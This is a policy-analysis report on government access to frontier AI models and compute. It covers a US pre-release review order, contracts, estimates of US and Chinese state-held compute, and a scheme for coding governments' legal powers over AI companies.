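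Even for cybersecurity, few organizations had access at first. About 200 firms had some version of Mythos in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and developers to need such abilities. Even if the number is only 100,000, the program had reached about 0.2% of them.

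### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials then had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

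- ask whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. For Fable 5, the public waited another 63 days. If the government used all 30 days and the public then waited as long as it did for Fable 5, officials would have the model about three months before ordinary customers.

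The White House went over the finished framework with companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents, citing people who had been briefed. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and leaves out open models. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a secure environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. If that account is right, some officials could briefly have freer use of a model than most of the people who built it.

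Sharing models with foreign governments is the least certain part. Axios could not establish whether any foreign governments qualify as trusted partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. According to Chatham House, the G7 countries discussed a trusted-partner scheme of their own in June.

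Britain's experience suggests allies may not always get early access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic did not give AISI the next version before its September release, though similar US organizations got it. The timing is consistent with a framework that favors American testers but does not show that the framework caused the decision.

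Critics also dispute that the arrangement is voluntary. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this with the account of two CNBC sources, who said in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners.

The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. It points to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release openly on June 26. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners, and the administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8. Refusing would have been risky for OpenAI, because the government had just forced Anthropic's models offline.

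This record justifies coding the US government as able to delay a release. It doesn't show that every release needs approval, because both interventions came before the framework was finished. Better evidence would come from a case where a developer declined a request and released its model anyway. If the government then did nothing, the framework would look voluntary in practice.

De Mooy, a critic of the review, considers it reasonable in principle because governments have long examined technologies with both civilian and military uses. She objects that officials have too much discretion, and wants published criteria, a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model, and a right of appeal. Five Democratic senators asked the administration similar questions in an August 3 letter, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for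 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Secrecy makes it especially hard to study control inside a country. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly approves its own party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened. But De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organizations in August and found no published rules for choosing them, so outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

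### Reading government contracts

Contracts are some of the best evidence of which models a government uses, but the amounts in headlines are often misleading. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. But the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its notice of the agreement.

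At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens written, $200 million buys 4 trillion tokens. That would supply about 11,000 people for a year if each used as much as Meta's employees do, about 1 million written tokens a day. The $2 million would supply about 110 people. Both user counts are upper limits because they exclude the cost of the tokens that the model reads.

Besides the value, an analyst should record four things about each contract:

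- Classification: whether the model runs on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for such systems in 2026. Military planning and intelligence work mostly happen there, so this contract could matter more than a larger one for office software.
- Permitted uses: what the developer forbids. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over such limits. A directive of June 5 then told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House.
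- Exclusivity: whether the government buys from one company, and whether that company can sell the same model to others. The Pentagon's four agreements in 2025 spread its purchases. A version that only one government can use would be a stronger sign of exclusive access than any contract value.
- Office: which part of the government holds the account. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department but reportedly kept using Mythos while the department was in court against Anthropic. A table with one row for the whole department would get one of them wrong.

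The June 5 directive is also evidence of demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the directive's instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". This instruction belongs in a dataset as a plan, because it does not show how many of those professionals have accounts.

Some agreements between governments and AI companies are not purchases. Britain's science department signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025 that was not legally binding and committed no money to buying its models. The memorandum's value in a dataset of contracts is zero, but it shows which office deals with the company, which helps when looking for later purchases.

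### A form for one model and one country

The form below covers one model, one country and one date. The example is Claude Mythos 5.2 in the United Kingdom in early December 2026.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Is the developer domestic? | No, American |
| Can the developer's staff in the country use the model? | Unknown |
| Did the government test it before release? | Unknown; not for Mythos 5.1 |
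| Does any government office use it for its own work? | Unknown |
| Can selected organizations use it? | Yes, if Anthropic approves them |
| How many have access? | Unknown |
| For what purposes? | Cybersecurity and life sciences |
| Can ordinary customers use it? | No, only Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards |
| How long have they waited for this type of access? | About eight months since Mythos Preview, and still waiting |
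| Is there a government contract? | Unknown |
| Who can withdraw access? | Anthropic or the US government |

An analyst should write "no" only when there is evidence that access is missing, and "unknown" when there is no evidence either way. Each answer also needs a dated source. The exact model name matters because the same form for Fable 5.2 would have "yes" for ordinary customers.

When many answers are unknown, the most useful next step is to ask the organizations that would have access. A national cybersecurity agency may confirm that it has used a model even when the developer will not name its customers. Parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests can turn up contracts, though usually not classified ones.

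## Counting the compute that governments and security services hold

Compute held by the state should be counted separately because a government that owns its chips and downloads an open-weight model can run AI without any company's consent. If it uses a company's chips instead, it depends on that company's cooperation, as Israel's defense ministry did when Microsoft cut off one of its units. The separate count is useful even where the state holds a tiny part of the national total, especially since monitoring a population takes so little compute.

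### Owned, reserved and subsidized machines

Governments pay for compute on very different terms, so a dataset needs a separate column for each arrangement:

- Owned: a public body holds title to the machine. The French public agency GENCI, for instance, owns Adastra2, a system with 112 AMD chips listed in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects.
- Reserved: a company owns the chips, and a contract sets some of them aside for the state. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes such a deal, in which Oracle gives the US Energy Department access to AI computing. The company can still object to a particular use, and it gets the capacity back when the contract ends.
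- Subsidized: a company owns the machine, and the state pays part of the cost. The state can use the machine only if the grant gives it that right. South Korea's government funded the AI model A.X K1, but SK Telecom itself bought the chips that trained it, up to 1,536 H200s.

Some machines don't fit neatly into any of these columns. Lux, which opened in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first supercomputer of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, according to Amir (2026) in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that it stands in a government laboratory but uses Oracle's cloud software. If Oracle's control plane determines who can log in, the government may need Oracle's cooperation to use the chips in its own laboratory.

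### The fall in the public share

In 2019 the world's most powerful AI machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge, and government machines remained the most powerful until at least mid-2023. Pilz and colleagues' data on clusters show the private share of compute rising from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Clusters with mixed ownership or funding make up the rest.

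Total compute in public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, or about 34-fold in six years, but private clusters grew faster, at 2.7-fold a year.

The dataset's coverage, 10–20% overall, is probably much better for government machines than for company ones, because governments publish more about their projects. Suppose it includes half of all public compute and 15% of the rest. The corrected public shares would be:

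2019: (60 ÷ 0.50) ÷ (60 ÷ 0.50 + 40 ÷ 0.15) = 31%

2025: (15 ÷ 0.50) ÷ (15 ÷ 0.50 + 85 ÷ 0.15) = 5%

The direction of the shift is therefore reliable, but the estimated shares depend on the assumptions used. Under these assumptions, companies already had most of the compute in 2019, and the state's share in 2025 was a third of the published figure.

The categories also don't match the compute a government can command. Pilz and colleagues count universities as public, although a minister usually can't tell a university what to run. They class a private project as mixed if a government paid more than 25% of its cost, whether or not the government can use the machine.

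Chip sales provide a separate check. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025. Governments worldwide could therefore own at most 29% of that compute, and must own far less, because the remainder also includes compute owned by smaller cloud companies, AI developers and most Chinese firms.

### The largest public AI machines

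The TOP500 ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it uses the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific simulation. China's LineShine, which leads the list, has no AI chips at all. OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing facility, gives Lux's speed as 0.317 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 in 8-bit and 40 in 4-bit. Only the 8-bit figure converts directly to H100-equivalents:

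20 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10,100

Headlines often give a supercomputer's speed in the number format that produces the highest figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* reports 2,200 exaFLOPS for two planned machines, Solstice and Equinox, with 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips between them. Dividing that speed by an H100's 8-bit speed gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but the correct figure is about 278,000 if the chips are as fast as GB200s. The first result is too high because the reported speed is for 4-bit operations and assumes a shortcut that skips zeros.

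An analyst can estimate the number of chips in Germany's JUPITER and Switzerland's Alps from a smaller machine with the same kind of chip. CNAS lists 464 chips for Poland's Helios, nearly all of them GH200s, which are about as fast as an H100. Helios scored 19.14 petaFLOPS (thousandths of an exaFLOPS) on the TOP500 test, or 0.041 per chip. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists scores of 1,000 petaFLOPS for JUPITER and 434.9 for Alps. At Helios's score per chip, that implies about 24,000 and 10,500 chips.

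The table sets each machine beside Colossus 1, the private site in Memphis with 200,000 H100-equivalents.

| Machine | Host | Status in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | US Energy Department | Planned | 253,000 | 127% |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | Running | 45,000 | 23% |
| Equinox | Argonne, US | Planned for 2026 | 25,000 | 13% |
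| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | Running | 24,000 | 12% |
| Alps | Switzerland | Running | 10,500 | 5% |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | Running | 10,100 | 5% |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | Running | 7,300 | 4% |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, UK | Running | 5,400 | 3% |

The six running machines together have about half the compute of Colossus 1. El Capitan's figure assumes about 45,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. This is consistent with what Pilz and colleagues found, that the machine had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200s. Frontier would count as 14,600 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, but its older chips run no faster in 8-bit.

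Aurora, at Argonne, probably belongs in the upper half of the table. It reached about 70% of El Capitan's score on a TOP500 test that mixes number formats, but that score doesn't convert to H100-equivalents. Frontier scored almost as high as Aurora.

Solstice would raise the total most, since it would have more than twice the compute of the six running machines combined. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gives its size as 100,000 chips. At 2,090 watts each, they would draw 209 megawatts, close to the 200 megawatts Tom's Hardware reports. But Lockwood found it unclear who is paying for the machine and where it will be located, so an analyst can't yet record it as state-owned.

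Private sites are growing too. Epoch AI lists a plan for 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, which would make it more than five times the size of Solstice.

### Military and intelligence compute

Some security compute is already in the table, because El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The NNSA, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has also announced two machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). Civilian programs can serve military ends too. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science, but its official goals include designing weapons systems faster, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

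Armies and intelligence services publish much less about their other machines. Analysts have four main sources, and each leaves out something important:

- Budgets show how much an agency may spend, but seldom how much goes to chips. The Genesis Mission has more than $5 billion in federal commitments. At $34,000 per chip that would buy 147,000 chips, but the money also pays for research, including a first group of 278 projects. Secret programs often appear only inside a larger total.
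- Tenders can name the chip, the quantity, the delivery date and sometimes the building. They are the best evidence when they exist. An agency can keep a tender secret, though, or buy through a contractor whose own orders are private.
- Classified cloud contracts may reveal the providers and a maximum value. Suppose an agency has a five-year contract worth up to $1 billion and pays $3 per chip-hour. It could rent 7,600 chips around the clock if it spent everything on them, or 760 if it spent a tenth. The contract's value can't show which is closer.
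- Power supply gives only an upper limit, as at any site. A 50-megawatt hall on a military base has room for about 60,000 H100-equivalents if it is full of GB200s. It might also hold nothing but disks of intercepted phone calls, and from outside the two would look much the same.

None of these sources shows what the chips are doing.

### A bounded estimate for the United States

It is still possible to put rough limits on the AI compute that US military, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies owned at the end of 2025. El Capitan gives a minimum of 45,000 H100-equivalents. A first maximum comes from subtracting known owners from world sales:

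| | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20.0 |
| Five largest US owners (71%) | −14.2 |
| China, including smuggled chips | −1.9 |
| CoreWeave and Colossus 1 | −0.8 |
| Everyone else | 3.1 |

The figure for CoreWeave assumes that its 850 megawatts of data centers hold 690 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the rate for H100s. The last row includes every other company, university and foreign government, so the agencies' share of it must be much smaller than 3.1 million.

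Power supply narrows the range. Even with GB200s, 3.1 million H100-equivalents would need about 2,600 megawatts, more than eight times the supply of Colossus 1. Somebody outside the government would probably notice that many secret substations and cooling plants. Suppose the agencies could fill at most 300 megawatts unnoticed, as much as Colossus 1 uses:

300 × 1,210 + 45,000 ≈ 408,000

The estimate is 45,000 to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. If 72% of the world's compute is in the United States, that is 0.3% to 3% of the national total. The lower limit is firm, but doubling the guess of 300 megawatts would nearly double the upper one. The estimate also omits any compute the agencies rent, which could be more than they own.

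### Why "sovereign AI" figures mislead

"Sovereign AI" projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's 2025 AI sales, but companies own most of these projects, so the figure doesn't measure how much governments bought. If governments owned a fifth of the projects by value, their share would be 3% of Nvidia's AI sales. The category also excludes the United States, so it would omit the US government's El Capitan supercomputer even if that machine used Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, the category overlaps with smaller cloud companies, so adding the two together counts some chips twice.

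CNAS uses a stricter definition, counting only projects with material public investment and an explicit link to national interests. It had found 185 by June 2026. About 59% were for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data, so roughly two in five did not mainly add compute.

A count of projects also ignores their size. Adastra2, with 112 chips, counts as one project, and so does the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. Money is not a much better measure of compute. The Abu Dhabi project has a budget of $3.54 billion, but 4,000 chips at $37,500 each would cost $150 million, about 4% of the budget. The rest must pay for other things or for chips that have yet to arrive. CNAS warns that its spending totals mix early announcements with money that governments have already spent. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed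 worldwide total, so a change in either country's plans could change that total substantially.

Projects called "sovereign" can still depend on other countries. Over three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and the latest update, but even these projects may run on foreign chips. Funding can also come from abroad, as in South Africa, where British and Canadian public bodies help fund a computing project at the University of Cape Town.

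### Whether a small state share protects anyone

When the state holds only a small share of compute, this protects most against abuses that need a lot of it. Replacing a million officials with the best available agents could take 500,000 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the highest estimate of what US security agencies hold. A president who wanted to do that would need compute from the large cloud companies, whose managers and engineers could refuse, stall or tell the press.

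The protection against surveillance is close to zero, because Isambard-AI alone has more than four times the 1,200 H100s needed to read everything that 50 million people write.

Even for the larger uses, a company's refusal is effective only if the law permits it and no rival takes the work. Anthropic obeyed the US order of June 2026, and the Israeli unit reportedly could have turned to Amazon. The protection offered by private ownership of most compute therefore depends largely on what the government can compel and what the contracts let companies refuse. Private ownership also creates the risk that a chief executive could misuse a company's chips.

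A larger public share of compute isn't necessarily more dangerous. Academic and industrial researchers can use GENCI's machines through a national allocation process, so a government that took one over for surveillance would have to displace scientists, who would notice. A secret machine at an intelligence agency has no such users. A dataset of state compute should record who allocates each machine's time as well as who owns it.

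## Estimating the state's share of AI compute in China

China publishes its total AI capacity but not who owns it. Ministries, state-owned companies, city governments and private firms all build data centers under the same national plans, so an analyst has to divide the official total among them using much weaker evidence.

### How China plans its compute

The "East Data, West Computing" program, begun in 2022, steers data centers from the crowded east toward western regions with cheap land and power. Planners chose eight hubs and ten clusters within them, and later added three zones that coordinate data centers with electricity supply, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Green power in Inner Mongolia, one of the hubs, costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and data from there takes at most 5 milliseconds to reach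 Beijing.

People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) reports that the eight hubs had more than 80% of China's AI capacity at the end of March 2026. Three of the hubs are the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so the figure is not the share in the west.

A site in a hub does not necessarily belong to the state. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026. Huawei, which says its employees own it, has its Horinger site there. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

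The state-owned telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run both data centers and the fiber between them. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile's contracted AI data centers total more than 7 gigawatts. At Horinger's ratio of about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 7 gigawatts would hold about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the official total for the whole country. Most of that capacity therefore can't contain working chips yet.

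Local governments compete to attract these projects. Qingyang, a city in Gansu province, had no large server halls when it became part of a hub in 2021, and had more than 110,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2025. (PFLOPS and EFLOPS are petaFLOPS and exaFLOPS, and Chinese documents often shorten PFLOPS to "P".) Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, spends 128 million yuan a year on its computing and AI industry, including 50 million yuan on vouchers for customers to rent compute, according to 廉 (2026). These subsidies give a city influence over a data center but not ownership of it.

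### What the national network can do

Planners want a national integrated computing network to connect these sites, so that a customer can send a job to whichever site suits it. For now, the network mostly lists capacity.

| Function | Late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| List capacity | Two government platforms monitor sites | Fuller, more automatic reporting |
| Sell capacity | An online marketplace has more than 200 providers | More providers and services |
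| Route jobs | Some companies and regions do it; a national platform is in testing | Routing between selected companies within five years |
| Set prices | No national price | Market pricing, with the rules undecided |

Two agencies run separate monitoring platforms, and their claims are easy to confuse. According to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), the National Data Administration's platform covered 1.45 million PFLOPS in August, and more than 20 organizations that schedule computing jobs had joined its test system. The platform's coverage was about 66% of the June national total. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs the other platform. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) reports that all 31 mainland provinces have connected to it, up from ten a year earlier, and lists unified scheduling as a next step.

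Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, which hosts the data administration's test platform. Gao expects the network to coordinate jobs among selected participants over the next five years, at first inside companies or between partners (Cheng, 2026, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*). Moving jobs freely between providers could take one or two decades.

Some routing already happens on a smaller scale. China Mobile's Hubei subsidiary, for example, is combining city data centers and idle machines from other owners on one scheduling platform. But Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that it is still undecided whether the country needs a single scheduling authority and how participants would share the proceeds.

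### Converting the official total

China's "intelligent computing" capacity was 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) specifies that this is at 16-bit precision. Dividing the total by an H100's 16-bit speed gives:

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

As a rough conversion, 1 PFLOPS is about one H100 and 1 EFLOPS is about a thousand. 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) gives the total a year earlier as 788 EFLOPS, which is about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

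Analysts should check the precision of each compute figure. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the program's 2025 goal as 300 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision. An Nvidia A100 does about 16 times as many 16-bit operations as ordinary 32-bit ones, so comparing that goal with the 16-bit figure of 2,185 EFLOPS would greatly overstate how far China was ahead of its goal. Advertised speeds are also twice as high when they assume the zero-skipping shortcut, so if every data center had reported those speeds, the true total would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

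The announcements don't break the total down by type of chip. The total could include Huawei's Ascend chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers, smuggled Nvidia chips, and old chips such as Nvidia's V100. Eight V100s count as one H100-equivalent, but they would be a poor substitute for an H100 when running a large model.

Some of the past year's growth may also come from better counting, because newly connected provinces may have reported machines that were already running. The total rose by 1,397 EFLOPS, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the roughly 1.2 million that China had legally acquired or made altogether by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

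### Comparing it with Epoch's 5%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official figure for the same date as 1.59 million PFLOPS, which is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official figure also uses 16-bit precision.

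| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owned by Chinese companies | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| Official total | 1.6 million | 8% |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips added | 1.9 million | 9% |

Smuggled chips could explain the whole gap between the official total and Epoch's lower ownership estimate, which excludes them. Epoch's estimate also omits smaller Chinese chipmakers, because it covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China. A delay between buying chips and running them should instead make the official total lower than Epoch's. The official figure is believable as a rough total, but it is not independent evidence of how many modern chips China has.

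The two sources also treat location differently. Official statistics cover facilities in mainland China, while Epoch assigns chips by the buyer's nationality. Neither includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Dividing the total among owners

No public list shows who owns China's AI chips, so the shares below are judgments, not statistical intervals. They are shares of the June 2026 total of 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

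| What counts as the state's | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that government bodies own | 1–10% | 22,000–220,000 |
| Also those of state-owned companies | 17–51% | 370,000–1.1 million |
| Also private machines that the state can direct | 66–100% | 1.5–2.2 million |

Beijing's public AI computing platform gives a sense of scale for the first row. It passed 10,000 PFLOPS in March 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). That is about the size of Lux at Oak Ridge. The government would need about two such platforms to hold 1% of the national total and about 22 to hold 10%. Public laboratories and the national supercomputing centers, of which Hanso counts 14 in 2023, probably bring it above 1%. But a "public" platform may belong to a company that the city owns, and so count only in the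 second row.

The estimate in the second row starts with the telecom companies. In 2025 China Mobile reported more than 43 EFLOPS of AI compute in its network, or about 5.5% of the mid-2025 national total. If China Telecom and China Unicom each had as much, the three together would have about 16%. Other state-owned companies, such as city investment firms, might add anywhere from nothing to 25%. This guess is the weakest part of the estimate and accounts for most of the width of the row's range.

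The best way to narrow the estimate would be to start with the largest sites. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of June, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). An analyst could identify as many of them as possible and look up their owners in the company registry.

According to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), the government's economic planners expect 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, most of it from enterprises. "Enterprises" includes state-owned ones such as China Mobile, so the forecast doesn't show how much of this computing capacity the state will own.

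In the third row, 66% is the share that the data administration's platform monitors. Officials can't necessarily run jobs on the machines they monitor, but they would have trouble directing machines they don't monitor. The 100% assumes that in an emergency the government could use its legal powers over everything on its territory. In ordinary times, the share it can direct without negotiating may be no higher than in the second row.

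### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Most of the difference between the second and third rows depends on large private companies. Epoch AI's single "China" category has no separate totals for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Tencent's accounts allow a rough estimate of its AI chip purchases. The company invested 79.2 billion yuan (about $11.7 billion) in 2025, according to China Securities Journal's *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026). If it spent half of that on AI servers at $34,000 per chip, it added about 170,000 chips. Some were probably slower than the H100, so the number of H100-equivalents could be much lower. The same method works for Alibaba, which also publishes accounts, but not for ByteDance, which is not publicly listed.

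Beijing's obstruction of H20 and H200 purchases is good evidence that officials can affect which chips Chinese companies buy, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what those companies' data centers run each day. A dataset should record these two kinds of influence separately.

Compute rented abroad would lower the state's share. If private Chinese firms rented another 500,000 H100-equivalents overseas, the state's share in the second row would fall from 17–51% to 14–42% of all the compute that Chinese organizations own or rent. Beijing could order a company to stop using a Malaysian data center, but could not seize the machines there. The US license requirement of November 2026 may shrink this rented capacity.

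### Usable capacity or idle machines

Chinese officials say national planning can turn scattered data centers into a shared resource, and some evidence supports this. Qingyang's growth shows that the state can get large sites built where there were none. The China Securities Journal reports that the yearly cost of leasing a high-speed link has fallen from possibly more than 1 million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan, making it commercially practical to send computing jobs to another region.

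A few sites are very busy. The director of the Weiqiao Guoke center says in *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (Economic Daily, 2026) that it uses nearly 100% of its compute, for work including industrial models and materials research. This only weakly supports national planning, because a center with steady industrial work would probably be busy without a national network.

MIIT put the utilization of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4% in July, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The figure covers more than AI chips, and "utilization" could refer to filled racks, rented hours or actual calculations. If customers rent 70% of a center's chips and keep them busy half the time, utilization is 70% measured by rentals but only 35% measured by calculations.

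The best evidence for waste comes from China's own institutions. CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that some AI data centers are used much more than others, and singled out those led by local governments or state investment platforms as needing improvement. 侯, 张 and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek行业大模型算力网加速应用生态白皮书*, likewise describe public compute that the state has built in large quantities but customers find hard to use. Neither group has an obvious reason to exaggerate the state's failures, although both study or build computing networks and so may gain from calling for better ones.

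Tencent's cloud chief, Dowson Tong (汤道生), says that the company's use of AI has surged but that the supply of compute still limits it. Such shortages can exist alongside idle machines because a company that needs thousands of modern, linked chips can't simply replace them with small groups of old ones in twenty cities. Jiangsu province is an example of how thinly local capacity can be spread. According to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), the province had 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute and 284 data centers at the end of 2025, which averages about 230 H100-equivalents per center.

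Rules on chips may make state-funded data centers harder to use. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Two data centers with the same official capacity could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a developer.

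The critics are probably right about frontier training. A machine the size of Beijing's platform would take more than five years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. Private companies have the customers, the engineers and some of the largest sites, so the state would need their cooperation as well as their chips.

Scattered machines are much less of a problem for inference. CAICT says centers with a few hundred PFLOPS are enough to run models or to train small ones. Reading everything that China's 1.4 billion people write would take about 34,000 H100s, at 1,200 per 50 million people. That is 1.5% of the official total and less than a tenth of even the low estimate for government bodies and state-owned companies combined. Poor utilization could even help, because the government could use idle machines for this without taking any from paying customers.

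Scheduling records would be the best evidence of whether the network is making compute more usable, if they showed how many chip-hours customers bought through it from providers they had not used before. MIIT's marketplace has more than 10,000 registered users, but that figure doesn't show whether any of them ran a large job.

### Chinese-language documents to read

National plans give targets, while technical and local documents give better evidence of what officials can see and do. The most useful are:

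- *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry. It sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. Reaching that from the June 2026 total requires growth of only about 40% a year, far below the 177% of the past year.
- *算力互联互通行动计划*, MIIT's action plan for connecting computing centers. It aims to connect the "public compute" (公共算力) of leading companies by 2026 and most of the country's by 2028. "Public" here describes compute on offer to outside customers, so an analyst should not count it as state-owned.
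- *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the technical design for the network's national, regional and industry nodes. It covers registration, trading, job scheduling and security monitoring, which makes it the best guide to what the network could eventually control.
- *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the interface specification for the city of Xiamen's scheduling platform. It lists the figures that data centers must report every day.
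- *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), Chongqing's plan to have 100,000 PFLOPS available for scheduling by 2027. Similar plans from other cities show which capacity local officials expect to direct, including sites in other provinces.
- *中国算力发展指数白皮书*, CAICT's white paper on how it measures national compute. An English translation is available as CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. It explains, for instance, that the count of general-purpose compute includes servers but not PCs or phones.

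The telecom companies' annual reports and tenders are also worth checking every year because they can link a number of chips to a state-owned buyer. When two documents give different figures, the analyst should first compare their dates and precision, and check whether each figure covers capacity that a company owns or capacity it can only schedule.

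## Coding a government's legal powers over AI companies and data centers

A government may have the legal power to order a company to use its chips in a certain way, even if the government neither owns the chips nor decides which jobs they run. An analyst can compare such powers across countries by answering the same questions about each law and turning the answers into scores, a method political scientists call coding.

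### The coding sheet

Each row of the sheet describes one law. Every item gets a score from 0 to 2, and a higher score means more power for the government.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Only the legislature | The head of government or the cabinet | One minister, an agency or a local official |
| Trigger | War, or an emergency that fits a legal definition | A defined threat or breach | A broad purpose, such as national defense |
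| Each of six demands | The law gives no such power | The text is ambiguous | The text clearly gives the power |
| Prior approval | A court or legislature must approve first | Review comes afterwards, or urgent measures can skip approval | None |
| Time limit on a measure | 90 days or less | Longer, or as long as the need lasts | None |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Fines, court orders or suspension | Prison |

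The six demands are:

- Information: records, test results or technical details of a model.
- Priority service: serving the government before other customers.
- New work: supplying something the company does not already sell.
- Model changes: retraining a model or removing its safeguards.
- Shutdown: stopping a service or dropping a customer.
- Seizure: taking over the building, the chips or the weights.

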